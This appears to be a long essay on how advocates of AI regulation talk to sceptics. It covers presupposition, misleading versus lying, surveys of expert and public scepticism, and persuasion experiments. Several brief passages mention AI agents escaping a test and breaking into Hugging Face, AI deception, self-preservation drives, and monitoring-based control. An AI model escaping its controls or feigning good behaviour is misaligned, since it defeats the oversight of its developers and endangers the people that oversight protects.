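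A presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted, often because of particular words in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "as we wrote this", which takes for granted that the writing happened at some time. Denying a sentence usually doesn't remove its presupposition. Yablo points out in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* that a person who says "I don't have to pick up my guru after all" still presumes that he has a guru.

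An advocate who says "when the hype dies down, we will still need testing rules" concedes more than one who says "even if it is hype", because she has accepted that it is hype. If a sceptic replies that we won't need the rules, he and the advocate still agree about the hype.

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that conversations follow a "rule of accommodation". If someone says something that makes sense only on a certain assumption, and nobody objects, everyone normally starts to take that assumption for granted. When a colleague mentions her guru, people generally carry on as if she has one. A sceptic who asks "why regulate a fad?" similarly assumes that AI is a fad. If the advocate answers "because fads can hurt people too", they will continue on that assumption, and listeners will hear two people who seem to agree on it. People can accept an assumption just for the sake of argument,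 but if the advocate later wants to say that AI might end the human race, she will have to reopen a question that the others may think she had settled.

The advocate can object when the assumption first comes up. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, distinguishes contradicting a statement from undermining its power. In earlier work she called one way of undermining it "blocking", which means bringing a presupposition into the open so that it doesn't go unexamined. Yablo gives an everyday example: "hold on a minute, you have a guru?" The advocate might say, "I wouldn't call it a fad, but fads can hurt people too." She hasn't tried to prove that AI is more than a fad, but she has stopped the two of them from taking for granted that it is one. When a sceptic says outright that AI is just hype, the assumption is already in the open, and she only has to say whether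 she agrees.

Contradicting him may work less well. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, writing about hateful speech, argued that it is easier to bring an idea into a conversation than to get it out again, and compared removing it to unringing a bell. Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, uses the example of police officers investigating the theft of a sheriff's hat to illustrate how ideas get in. While they are listing known thieves, naming the deputy would be odd. Once somebody suggests an inside job, anyone can name him. An officer who insists that it was not an inside job keeps everybody thinking about the deputy.

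Lepoutre extends McGowan's point to ordinary political misinformation, but is more hopeful that people can answer it. He distinguishes negative counterspeech, which denies the false claim, from positive counterspeech, which offers a true account instead. An advocate following his advice would describe how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July, without using the word "hype". Whether people believe a claim more after hearing someone deny it is an empirical question. Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023), in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, survey several ways of answering harmful speech and hold that the right one depends on the context and the speaker. An AI company's employee, for instance, will sound like a salesman if he says that AI isn't hype, however he phrases it.

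Most of this work concerns speech that the philosophers take to be false or hateful. Calling AI hype is not hateful, and it may be right. If it is, an advocate who blocks the remark delays accepting a true assumption, which does little harm as long as she then discusses it with the person who made it. It would be worse to use "hold on a minute" as a trick to keep his view out of the conversation altogether.

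Advocates can also undermine their own case. Veber (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, examines the role of presupposition in what he calls pseudo-defences of free speech on campus. A comparable defence of AI regulation would be "let the doomers have their fantasies, we just want basic testing". An advocate who said this while privately fearing extinction would be dismissing her own main reason for wanting the testing as a fantasy.

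### Whether misleading is better than lying

According to Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), a person lies when she knowingly says something false, intending to deceive, and deliberately misleads when she says something true to give her audience a false belief. Saul's example of a lie is "I'm an expert on statistics", and her example of a misleading truth is "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel".

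An advocate who fears extinction would be lying if she said "I agree, it's all hype" to win the listener over. Saying "even if it is hype" would be deliberately misleading if she intended him to conclude that she isn't worried. If she only foresees that he will conclude this, she doesn't meet Saul's definition, but she would still be a liar under Leahy and Alfour's broader one. Many advocates are probably in this position, because they are thinking about the testing rule and have given little thought to what the listener will believe about them.

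Most people feel that misleading is less bad than lying, and many prominent philosophers have agreed. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that misleading is no better, other things being equal, except in very special contexts, so a person who feels she has to deceive might as well lie. Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, reviews the debate, reaches a similar conclusion, and rejects a recent argument by Herzog for the traditional view. If they are right, an advocate who misleads people can't excuse herself by pointing out that she only said "even if".

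A defender of the traditional view might answer that the listener drew the false conclusion himself and could have asked. That seems weak when he trusts her, because trust stops people from asking. But in real conversations everything else is seldom equal. After "even if it is hype" he can still ask "do you think it is?", and a truthful answer would easily correct the mistake. After a lie she would have to confess or lie again. So she has some reason to prefer the misleading reply to the lie, if she would answer the question truthfully. Eli Tyre drew the line for policy people in much the same place. Adding the disclaimer would be better than either, though.

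### Private talk and public writing

People worried about AI have argued on internet forums over whether holding back one's own views matters more in private or in public. One participant was much less comfortable with doing so in a small conversation. Two people talking have time to clear up misunderstandings, so if one lets a remark pass, the other has good reason to think she agrees with it. Readers of a newspaper column on deepfake fraud don't expect its writer to list everything else she believes about AI.

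Another participant leaned the other way, and was more willing to work around one person's biases in a direct exchange than in public writing. Many readers of a public essay will know things that its writer doesn't. They can learn from her real reasons, or correct them, only if she gives those reasons instead of ones chosen for their effect.

These arguments are about different harms, and both seem right. Silence about one's own reasons misleads a friend in conversation more than it misleads a reader, but a writer who hides her reasons hides them from more people, including those best able to tell her that she is wrong. Short meetings are especially difficult because an advocate with two minutes of an official's time can't mention everything, and the official will naturally assume that she chose what worries her most.

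One commenter in the forum discussions also raised a rule stricter than a ban on lying. Under this rule, people should not say even true things if they expect them to move the listener's beliefs in the wrong direction. The commenter was thinking of people who are extremely frightened of AI but talk mainly about recommender systems, the software that decides what people see online. Their listeners may conclude that political polarisation is the main worry.

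Nobody could follow this rule perfectly, because a true remark can change beliefs that the speaker never thought about. The advocate may also misjudge which direction is wrong. If she is mistaken about AI, she moves the listener in the wrong direction whenever she persuades him. But she knows what she thinks, so when she gives him a more accurate picture of her own views, she moves that belief in the right direction whichever of them is right about AI.

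### A worked example

A true but partial statement can mislead a hearer about what the speaker believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hearer gives a 50% chance that a speaker takes extinction seriously. He thinks she would talk only about deepfakes 20% of the time if she does, and 80% of the time if she doesn't. If she then gives a talk only about deepfakes, he should lower his estimate from 50% to 20%.

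Imagine 100 speakers, 50 of them worried about extinction and 50 not. Ten of the worried speakers and 40 of the others would give the deepfake talk. Only 10 of the 50 people who give it are worried, so a hearer should lower his estimate of the chance that the speaker is worried from 50% to 20%. If she is worried, she has made him much more confident that she isn't, although she said nothing false and he reasoned correctly.

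Now suppose that she adds a disclaimer, which he thinks a worried speaker would give 90% of the time and an unworried one 5% of the time. Starting again from 50%:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.45 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 95%

If she gives the deepfake talk first and the disclaimer a week later, he starts from 20% instead and ends at about 82%, assuming the earlier talk doesn't change how he reads the disclaimer. He might well read it less charitably because the talk left it out.

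These results depend on what the hearer expects of speakers. If he has learnt that worried speakers often stick to deepfakes, say 60% of the time, his estimate falls only to about 43%. If he thinks they do so just as often as everyone else, he learns nothing about her from the talk. He would then go on suspecting campaigners who care only about deepfakes of a larger fear that they don't have. The disclaimer can also be weaker evidence. If he believes that AI companies profit from talk of doom, he may think an unworried speaker would give it 45% of the time, in which case it raises his estimate only to about 67%.

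The example also covers only his belief about what she thinks. He can be 95% sure that she fears extinction and remain just as sure that she is wrong to. The example also assumes that he keeps listening after the disclaimer. If he doesn't, he learns her view but never hears her argument for the testing rule, and if she wanted his support, she may have lost it. She could save the disclaimer for the end so that he hears the argument first, but he might then feel tricked. Readers who give up halfway through a newspaper column would never reach a disclaimer at the end.

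## What people who dismiss AI risk believe, and why

A listener who says that AI is just hype may mean that machines will never be very capable, or won't be for a long time. He may see AI as a tool that people can switch off. Or he may object to talk of AI risk because he thinks it draws attention away from present harms or helps companies sell their products. Many people hold several of these beliefs at once, and an advocate can agree with different parts of each.

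A 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how common different reasons for dismissing AI risk are among the public. Pollsters asked 1,101 American adults about a statement, signed by many well-known AI scientists, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the 342 who disagreed, 36% wrote that other problems mattered more, 23% that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% that it wasn't a threat yet. About 9% said that people would stay in control, and only 3% mentioned science fiction. The statement probably raised the 36% figure by inviting people to compare AI with nuclear war, and the reasons people write down aren't always the ones that persuaded them. Still, advocates who worry mainly about sounding like science fiction may be preparing for an objection that few people have.

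### AI will not become that capable

When GPT-3 was still the best-known language model, an interviewer who took AI risk seriously spoke to 22 doubters within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One argued that current systems only capture statistical relationships, and that general intelligence needs something more, which nobody has identified. On this view, capturing those relationships better doesn't help anyone find what is missing. Others thought that scientists would have to understand the brain first, that chips would run into physical limits, or that the world is too unpredictable for intelligence to bring much power.

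An advocate can agree that today's systems lack something, and that passing an exam is poor evidence of being able to do a job. But if nobody knows what is missing, she can't agree that it must take a long time to find. She can also point out that engineers built working language models without first learning how the brain handles language.

Objections based on what AI can't yet do tend to become outdated as AI improves. One interviewee thought that a computer would never make a reasonable prediction of its own about something as complicated as when human-level AI will arrive. Chatbots can now give a reasoned answer to that question, though the interviewee might still deny that they understand it. A sceptic today may have much better reasons, so the advocate should ask what they are before answering older objections.

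### It is too far off

*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes and centred on arguments for worrying about advanced AI. Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AI of roughly human generality. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, with some giving more than one answer. These forecasts are mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022.

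Someone who expects such AI in a century can still think it will be dangerous when it comes. Many of those who rejected the extinction statement concluded that nobody needs to worry about AI now because it can't wipe people out now. They presumably also assumed that the danger will stay distant, or that there will be time to prepare once it is visible.

The advocate can agree with people who dismiss AI risk that present models pose a low risk, as Evan Hubinger does, but she has to dispute their assumption that there will be time to respond later. She might ask the listener how much warning he expects and how long governments would need to agree on rules. He may have a decent answer, because rules written for AI systems that nobody has built may well not fit the systems that are eventually built.

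### People can switch it off

Critics of AI risk make most of their arguments in newspapers, blogs and interviews. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates three of them as premises and conclusions. One, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that a superintelligence can threaten humanity only if people let it past several points where they could have stopped it. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and then fail to shut it down. The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk,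 though mostly from misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think people would have little chance of stopping a superintelligence once they had built it, because it could make money on the financial markets, hack its way to weapons and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. But these powers follow from their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. A sceptic who doubts that such a thing is possible has no reason to accept this argument, so the advocate still has to argue that AI could become that capable.

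They see more hope in not building a dangerous model, but doubt that people would recognise one in time or agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for in 2023. The advocate can agree with Pinker here, since many advocates also say "don't build one". But she disagrees with him about whether companies will refrain without a law requiring it.

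Other sceptics say the danger comes from people. In what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty, AI threatens human existence only when people are careless, selfish or malicious. Society can therefore deal with the threat by tackling those failings, which it has good reason to do anyway, and needn't spend much on studying an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks fit this description. But if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, including carelessly handing research over to machines, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide which failings to tackle. Working that out may require studying takeover after all. Someone arguing that AI is dangerous can add that building a machine one can't control is also a human failing, and can accept nearly everything in the argument except its conclusion.

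### The talk distracts from present harms

In the version of this argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm that AI does today by drawing investment into AI, letting executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion towards the future and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist.

They find little evidence that the talk has these effects. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risk, so he doesn't seem to have been distracted by the distant future. Public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown.

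This shows that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, might help with present harms and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

An advocate can agree that present harms are real and deserve laws, and admit that her cause competes with others for an official's time. But she has to dispute the idea that officials must neglect one to address the other. She should also expect to hear the objection more often from younger people. Among those who rejected the extinction statement, 43% of the younger half said that other things mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half, and climate change came up often. If she seems to rank AI above climate change, she confirms such a listener's suspicions.

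### The talk is marketing

Swoboda and colleagues treat the suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch as part of the distraction argument, but a person can hold it without caring much about present harms. It is also a belief about the speakers rather than about AI, so an advocate can share most of it, including the view that executives shouldn't write their own rules. She only has to dispute the idea that a warning is false because the speaker gains from it. She can add, as Swoboda and colleagues do, that tobacco and energy companies generally played down the dangers of their products, and that many who signed the 2023 statement had no stake in an AI company.

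The pollsters who grouped the public's reasons for rejecting that statement didn't list marketing among the main themes, so their survey doesn't show how many sceptics hold this view today.

People can question sceptics' motives too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critic of the best-known sceptical essay suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting the same. Even if the critic is right about this, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

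### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change the world, but gradually, because inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to use them, and adjusting firms, laws and habits all take time. Electricity barely showed in the productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained much from it only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines. People move more slowly still where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool for predicting sepsis, which used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its clues, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two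 thirds of cases in hospitals.

They therefore expect change over decades even if AI itself improves quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tell readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 that a dull release is no reason to agree with them, just as a breakthrough would be no reason to disagree. They reject the label "AI skeptics", but they are sceptical about catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

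People who call AI risk "speculative" mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. An advocate who takes "speculative" to mean "silly" will miss a chance to ask which research would answer the question, and what people should do until they have the results.

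Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent because human power comes from tools, and AI is one more tool. They predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, objected that humans didn't evolve to be as good as possible at forecasting. They replied that he had missed their point, which was about people with training and computers. Both predictions are testable, and an advocate will persuade them more by discussing the test results than by discussing evolution.

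To control AI, they rely less on giving it the right values than on external limits, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and access only to what a task requires. They argue that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They would treat a system that only pretended to behave as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect the deception. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed thought similarly, expecting developers to solve such problems during their ordinary work or catch them in testing.

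Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July is a possible counterexample, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a task and a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and could blame the controls, as Amazon's Eric Brandwine did. An advocate could accept that reply and use it to argue that companies need enforceable rules for what they run in their own laboratories.

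They oppose licences for building powerful AI and bans on releasing models openly, because they think such measures concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies fails. But they also list policies that would help whichever view of AI is right, including early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection. An advocate can argue for any of these without pretending to accept a premise she rejects. She can probably also argue for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs, since a legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell observes that its argument doesn't extend to such laws.

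*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out where Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* group about the next few years. The two sides found it hard to argue about the rest. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can control AI without aligning it. He puts great weight on whether AI could improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss this, because they think obstacles outside the machine would remain however clever it became. Even if an advocate proved to them that AI can improve itself, they wouldn't regard that as decisive.

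### What AI researchers think

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 10% responded, giving a sample of 111. Roughly two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth did safety research. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. He took the survey's nine statements from objections that researchers had raised in Gates's interviews.

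For eight of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
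| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

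Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that they could switch it off, and that others overstate the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution.

Many people don't fit these tendencies. If 43% think that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% think that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must hold both views. An advocate can ask these people what they would like researchers to do about the risks without first persuading them that the risks are large.

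The sample is small, and people who find the subject ridiculous may not have answered the survey. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. So the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how many researchers hold them.

### Whether information would change their minds

Many of Field's respondents didn't know AI safety terms. About 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21% said so of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 23% said so of scalable oversight, ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Those who knew less also worried less. Of the people unfamiliar with scalable oversight, 41% agreed that we can always turn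 AI off, compared with 15% of those familiar with it. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The survey doesn't show that, though it may be true of some people. Someone who already thinks the risk is absurd has little reason to read about it, while someone who fears it will soon learn the terms. The safety researchers, who know the terms from their work, could also account for part of the pattern. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but nobody would expect an astronomer to start believing in it after learning the term.

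The link between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated is also fairly weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 29% still thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. A sceptic could also apply Field's reasoning to the most concerned participants, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and argue that their fear might come from not knowing how the systems work.

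Field also tested whether reading would change people's opinions. Each participant rated the nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. In one text, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, summarises the worry about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction.

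Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. Readers liked Russell's text best. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that simply extended a trend.

Field takes the small shifts as a sign that the two outlooks are robust, but the experiment can't really show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading an extract for five minutes is also a poor test of what a longer explanation could do.

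Gates's interviews were much longer. When Gates followed up with the researchers five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. Of 58 people asked whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, 24 said yes, but the interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. The study had no comparison group, and people can change their beliefs without becoming more concerned. Gates also acknowledged that few invitees replied, which biased the sample towards friendly people, although the invitation hadn't mentioned AI safety.

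According to Field, Gates's work also indicated that machine-learning researchers prefer material that is written by other machine-learning researchers, technical, and not too philosophical. An advocate choosing a paper for a sceptical engineer should probably follow these preferences, though the engineer may enjoy the paper and still think its conclusion is wrong.

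## Experiments on fitting a message to a doubtful audience

Severin Field's short texts barely moved the opinions of AI researchers. Psychologists have run much larger experiments on climate change, conspiracy theories and party politics, often with audiences that start out just as doubtful. Some wrote messages that appealed to listeners' values, or promised them benefits largely unrelated to the problem they doubted. Others answered listeners' own reasons with evidence. Answering people's reasons has produced the largest effects, though mostly on questions where the facts are well established.

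### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means defending a position by appealing to moral values the audience holds, rather than the values that usually lead people to that position. Most research on it draws on moral foundations theory. Surveys by the psychologists who developed the theory suggest that American liberals care more than conservatives about preventing harm and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity.

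*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that opinion pieces and public-service announcements about the environment appealed largely to harm and care. It also found that messages describing environmental damage as a kind of impurity largely closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes.

For *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), the same two psychologists asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write a few sentences that would convince conservatives, and offered successful writers a chance of a $50 bonus. About 74% of the liberals appealed to liberal values such as equal rights, and only 9% to conservative ones. A third contradicted conservative values, for example by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law. When 84 conservatives tried to persuade liberals to support making English the official language,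 only 8% appealed to liberal values. Feinberg and Willer couldn't tell whether these writers had misjudged the other side or had avoided arguments they disagreed with because they didn't want to endorse them. People who dislike saying "even if it is hype" when they argue about AI risk may have the second motive.

Feinberg and Willer then wrote reframed arguments themselves. In one experiment, 258 people read a short article in favour of universal health care. Some read that health care is a basic right, and others that a country with many uninsured people has more unclean, infected and diseased citizens. Conservatives who read about disease rated Obamacare, the 2010 health-care law, 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who read about rights. Liberals rated it about the same after either article. In another experiment, with 306 volunteers, liberals supported high military spending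 0.52 points more after reading that the armed forces help disadvantaged people out of poverty than after reading about national unity and greatness.

A reframed message can work better than the usual one only because the usual one annoys people. To check this, Feinberg and Willer gave some of 261 people from a university's alumni pool an article on the history of skiing as a comparison. Conservatives who read that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage about half a point more than conservatives who read about skiing. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 1.02 points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

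The "conservatives" in these comparisons were also fairly moderate. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effects for someone one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant, and their participants leaned liberal. In the health-care experiment, that person scores about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. The result is therefore better evidence about people near the middle than about committed opponents. Participants also gave their opinions straight after reading. As evidence of a longer-lasting effect, Feinberg and Willer cite a study by Kidwell and colleagues in which appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle over 14 weeks.

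### Whose values the audience hears

In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) review research on why the technique works. The main explanation is that people see the argument as matching their own convictions. But Wolsko and colleagues found that patriotic appeals for the environment persuaded conservatives largely because readers thought a conservative had written them. If the writer was a liberal, the message worked partly by misleading readers about her politics. A disclaimer would correct that belief but might also make the message less persuasive.

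The technique doesn't always depend on this mistake. *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022) reports two experiments with 4,138 people in total. A presidential candidate won more support for his progressive economic platform when he presented it in terms of more conservative values. His platform was openly progressive, so voters probably didn't take him for a conservative. Feinberg and Willer still doubt that the technique would work for a speaker the audience loathes.

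Attempts to repeat the environmental results have gone less well. The patriotic appeals came from *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016). Voit, Twardawski and Fischer repeated that work in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (2026), after publishing their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis later. Appeals to conservative values did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of their two studies. Feinberg and Willer had already acknowledged some inconsistent results in 2019, and suggested that those messages might not have tied the policy closely enough to the value. That may be true, but the technique is hard to test if researchers can always blame a failure on the wording.

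An advocate worried about AI would also have to guess which values to appeal to. Suspicion of the AI companies comes from the left in Jacobin and from the right in HotAir, so she can't infer much about a listener's politics from his scepticism, but she could ask him. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have studied deep canvassing, in which canvassers hold long doorstep conversations and ask people about their own lives and views. Feinberg and Willer describe a field experiment on abortion rights by Kalla, Levine and Broockman, in which canvassers' appeals were persuasive when they drew on a moral value that the resident had expressed earlier in the conversation.

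Once she knows his values, she still has to decide whether she can sincerely appeal to them. A supporter of universal health care may not want to call uninsured people unclean, even if doing so persuades conservatives. But many reframed arguments about AI don't require that kind of compromise. If a listener cares about national independence, she can say that a few companies shouldn't be able to put the country at risk without its consent, and she probably believes it.

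### Promising other benefits

A speaker can also leave the disputed danger aside and offer other reasons for the same policy. In *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers*, Bain, Hornsey and colleagues argued that scientific evidence is unlikely to convert many deniers, because their attitudes increasingly reflect ideology, but that people can act without being converted. Among 155 deniers, those who thought action on climate change would make society more caring, or more advanced economically and technologically, intended to do more for the environment. In an experiment with 347 people, messages about these benefits raised intentions to act more than a message about the dangers of climate change did.

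*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) tested whether people support climate action more when it is justified by benefits other than reducing climate risk. This is close to telling a sceptic that even if AI is hype, testing it will protect his children from fraud. In two survey experiments with 1,664 people in all, Bernauer and McGrath justified climate policy by the reduction in climate risk, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. They measured willingness to support action in three ways, from personal behaviour to public policy (Vox, 2016). The alternative justifications had no consistent or statistically significant effect on any of these measures, either in the whole sample or among climate sceptics.

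The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Bain's team studied deniers and asked what they intended to do, while Bernauer and McGrath drew on the wider American public and also asked about policy. An advocate who hopes to win over sceptics with side benefits can cite the Bain experiment, but the larger pair of experiments offers little support for that approach.

Bernauer and McGrath's participants supported climate action about as much when they read about climate risk as when they read other justifications. The researchers therefore advised policymakers to keep reducing climate risk as their main justification. If the same held for AI, an advocate could give her real reason for a testing rule without losing support, and she would avoid misleading anyone about it. But the public is much more familiar with climate risk than with the risk of an AI takeover, so she can't assume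 her reason would work as well.

### When people dislike the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions, a tendency Campbell and Kay (2014) called solution aversion. Rode and Ditto (2021) cite them when explaining why American conservatives are more sceptical about climate change. The usual remedies involve government intervention, which conflicts with a preference for small government.

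Something similar could happen with AI. Someone who is told that AI might kill everyone and that governments must halt its development worldwide may deny the danger because he can't stand the idea of a halt. The drawbacks of a halt affect whether it is worth adopting, but they aren't evidence about whether the danger exists. The bias could also run the other way. Someone who has long wanted to rein in technology companies may find the danger easier to believe because it gives him another reason to do so.

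An advocate who suspects solution aversion could ask the listener what he thinks he would have to support if the danger were real. If he says government licences for every start-up, she can tell him whether she wants that, and then they can discuss the danger separately. This helps if she wants something milder than he fears. If she wants a worldwide shutdown, as MIRI does, she can't honestly reassure him, and proposing only a testing rule would hide the policy he would most object to.

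The idea is also easy to abuse. A listener who gives a reason for doubting AI risk deserves an answer to it, and saying "you only think that because you hate regulation" doesn't address the reason. Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that answering a person's stated reasons works better than many psychologists expected.

### Answering a person's own reasons

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to argue people out of conspiracy theories had failed because a general rebuttal misses most of what convinced each believer. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and each has different evidence for it. A popular account instead holds that people believe conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs, such as feeling in control, certain or unique. If that is right, facts should do little to change their minds, because they want to believe.

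In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers included only people who rated it above the midpoint. Some of them then had a three-round conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory by answering the evidence they had given. The others talked with it about something unrelated. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average, and all participants knew they were talking to an AI.

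In the original analysis, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated one in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, belief after ten days and two months did not differ significantly from its level just after the conversation. The effect held for theories about fraud in the 2020 election, and belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell slightly. But most participants went on believing, and only about 27% of those who had the debunking conversation in the first study ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the others. The psychological account also had some support, because the effect was only about 6 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview.

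In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same data.

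A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested which parts of the conversation mattered. Its 1,297 participants each talked with GPT-4 under one of eight conditions. The conversations still worked when the model was brief, when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when the researchers told people outright that the model would try to change their minds. They failed only when the model tried to persuade without presenting counterevidence.

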